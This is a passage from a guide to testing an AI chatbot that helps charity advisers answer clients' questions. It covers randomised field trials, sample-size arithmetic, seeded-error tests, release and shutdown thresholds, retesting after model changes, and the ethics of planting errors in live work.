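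To test the whole path, some advisers have to use the tool on live cases while others work without it, preferably assigned at random. Supervisors can check every answer at first. Evaluators then check both groups' advice against the rules and follow a sample of clients for several months. NIST hopes that field testing will show whether, how often and for whom an AI system's effects are good or bad. Who is affected matters here because an average could hide that, for example, disabled clients do worse.

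It is also useful to watch employees do the same task with and without the tool. Staff at Britain's Department for Business and Trade planned to do this with Microsoft's Copilot, to check the time savings that users had recorded in diaries (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*). The observer could also grade the finished work.

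Small trials of this kind rarely detect harm. An 80% chance of detecting a change of d in an accuracy rate a requires roughly 16a(1 − a)/d² checked cases in each group. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,000 cases per group, and detecting a fall to 78% takes about 6,400. The 14-week pilot in Los Angeles had a comparison group, but its chatbot gave at most about 560 answers. Even if a trial shows no harm, a charity of that size should use it to look for unexpected problems and base its estimates on the seeded errors.

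### How many trials are enough

If staff catch all 30 errors planted on critical questions in a test, they could still miss one in ten such errors in the long run. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5% when q equals 3/n. With no misses in 100 trials, the rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is probably below 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss.

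When thirty advisers each see ten errors, the 300 results are correlated, because a careless adviser will tend to miss several. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions each adviser answers and ρ is the correlation between one adviser's results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 2%.

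The trial needs enough questions as well as enough people. Gosciak and colleagues used simulations to estimate that they needed about 120 participants, including 30 without the chatbot. They assumed that trusting a wrong suggestion would reduce a caseworker's chance of being right by 10 points. The actual reduction was about 20 points overall and 45 on easy questions, so 125 people were more than enough to detect it. But only four easy questions appeared with a wrong suggestion, and recruiting another hundred caseworkers would not have shown whether those four were typical.

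### Step 8: fix the conditions for release and for stopping

Before it sees any results, the charity should write down what would make it release the tool, hold it back or switch it off. Once a team has spent a year on a tool, almost any figure can look good enough. The thresholds below are examples, and each organisation has to choose its own.

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Release for one type of question | Staff accuracy with the tool exceeds unaided accuracy by more than the margin of error |
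| Release for critical questions | No planted error gets past both adviser and supervisor in 300 trials |
| Suspend one topic | The tool still gives an old rule one working day after it changed |
| Switch the tool off | Staff trace a serious loss to an error that the checks should have stopped |

The trial has to test the same arrangement that clients will get. The Home Office's specialists removed faulty summaries during its pilot, so the results could not support a release without that check. If supervisors approve every answer in the charity's trial, the charity cannot use the results to justify dropping that approval.

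Someone must have the authority to switch the tool off without waiting for a committee, and advisers must be able to work without it the next morning. The charity should also decide how it will contact clients who received wrong advice. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that after a quality reviewer identified an inaccurate answer, nobody went back to the caller to correct it.

Frequent monitoring creates false alarms. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a problem, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64%. The charity can require stronger evidence for statistical signals, but it should still investigate a single serious loss at once.

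### When to test again

The charity will have to test again when its documents or the model change. It can't repeat all eight steps for each new document, so it needs a rule for how much to repeat.

Device regulation offers a model. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026), the amount of evidence a maker submits depends on its critical tasks. If a modified device has no new critical tasks and the changes do not affect existing ones, the maker can explain why. Otherwise it may have to submit a full report that includes tests with users. The charity could adopt something similar:

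| What changes | What to test again |
|---|---|
| One rule in the documents | The tool's answers on that rule and its exceptions, in several wordings |
| The language model or search method | The tool's accuracy on every type of question, and a smaller seeded-error trial |
| The screen, citations or warnings | The seeded-error trial |
| The supervisor's role | The later check and the test calls |

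A new model needs a new estimate of w as well as p, because a model that writes better may make its remaining mistakes more convincing, which would lower w. A few advisers should therefore see some of the new model's own errors. Suppliers may also replace a model without saying so. The contract should require notice, and running a fixed set of questions every week can reveal unannounced changes.

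### Whether to plant errors in live work

Most seeded-error trials need only closed cases and actors. But these simulations cannot test whether staff stay alert after using a tool for six months and rarely seeing it make a mistake. An organisation could test this by occasionally planting an error in everyday work, but that would deliberately put a client at risk.

Planting an error is defensible only if someone can be certain of stopping it. With written replies, the software can hold any message based on a planted answer until an evaluator has read it. Evaluators should not plant errors in answers used on phone calls, because nobody can take back what has been said. They should also exclude critical questions, and clients in urgent need, for whom even a delayed reply could do harm.

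To treat staff fairly, managers should tell them that tests will happen, but not when, and should not use the results to punish individuals. If advisers think they could lose their jobs for missing a planted mistake, they may reject good answers to be safe. They also need to learn the right answer on the same day, because they could otherwise repeat the mistake in later advice.

Test calls involve a milder deception, but they take up time that real clients need. The charity can keep the calls short and stop them during a crisis. Making them all in quiet hours would be kinder to clients, but it would miss the busy hours, when hurried advisers probably make most of their mistakes.

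### Objections

These tests take a modest amount of staff time, though many organisations will say they cost too much. In the caseworker trial, 45 questions at a median of about 37 seconds each took roughly half an hour per person, or about 60 hours for all 125 people. The Canadian auditors' 150 calls to the general lines averaged 50 minutes, or about 125 hours in all, most of it spent on hold. Writing good questions and agreeing on the answers takes longer, and requires experts that a small charity may not have.

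Charities that use the same tool can share this work. Gosciak and colleagues plan to publish their 770 questions, which other groups could adapt to their own state's rules. A shop that wants help with refund questions can reasonably do much less testing than an asylum department. But ten advisers cannot provide 300 independent trials on critical questions, even if each trial takes little effort. A small charity that cannot use evidence from others should not use the tool for those questions, or should have it show the relevant passages without writing an answer.

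A second complaint is that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. They do, but they are not always more careful. In the caseworker trial, 37% failed an attention check. Comparing two groups who both know about the test removes some of this problem, because extra care should raise accuracy in both. Some of it remains, since people who suspect a test may doubt the tool in particular. Unannounced test calls are the best safeguard. If advisers reject planted errors in the trial but repeat the same errors to callers, the charity should rely on the results from the calls.

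The strongest objection to testing before release is that delay also hurts people. On the hard questions in the caseworker data, a tool that is 85% accurate would raise staff accuracy from 22% to about 60%. A charity that answers 1,000 such questions a month would give about 370 more correct answers each month. A year of testing could leave thousands of clients with wrong advice that the tool would have prevented, and incident reports would not include these cases.

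This is a good argument against waiting for all eight steps before releasing anything. Advisers can start with topics where they often fail without help and a mistake is easy to reverse, while testing continues on the rest. The charity would have to define the starting topics by subject, because an adviser who asks a question does not know whether the researchers would have called it hard. It would also have to make the tool decline questions on other topics, because advisers will ask them. Since advisers already do well on easy questions, the charity can take longer to test the tool on those with little harm to clients.
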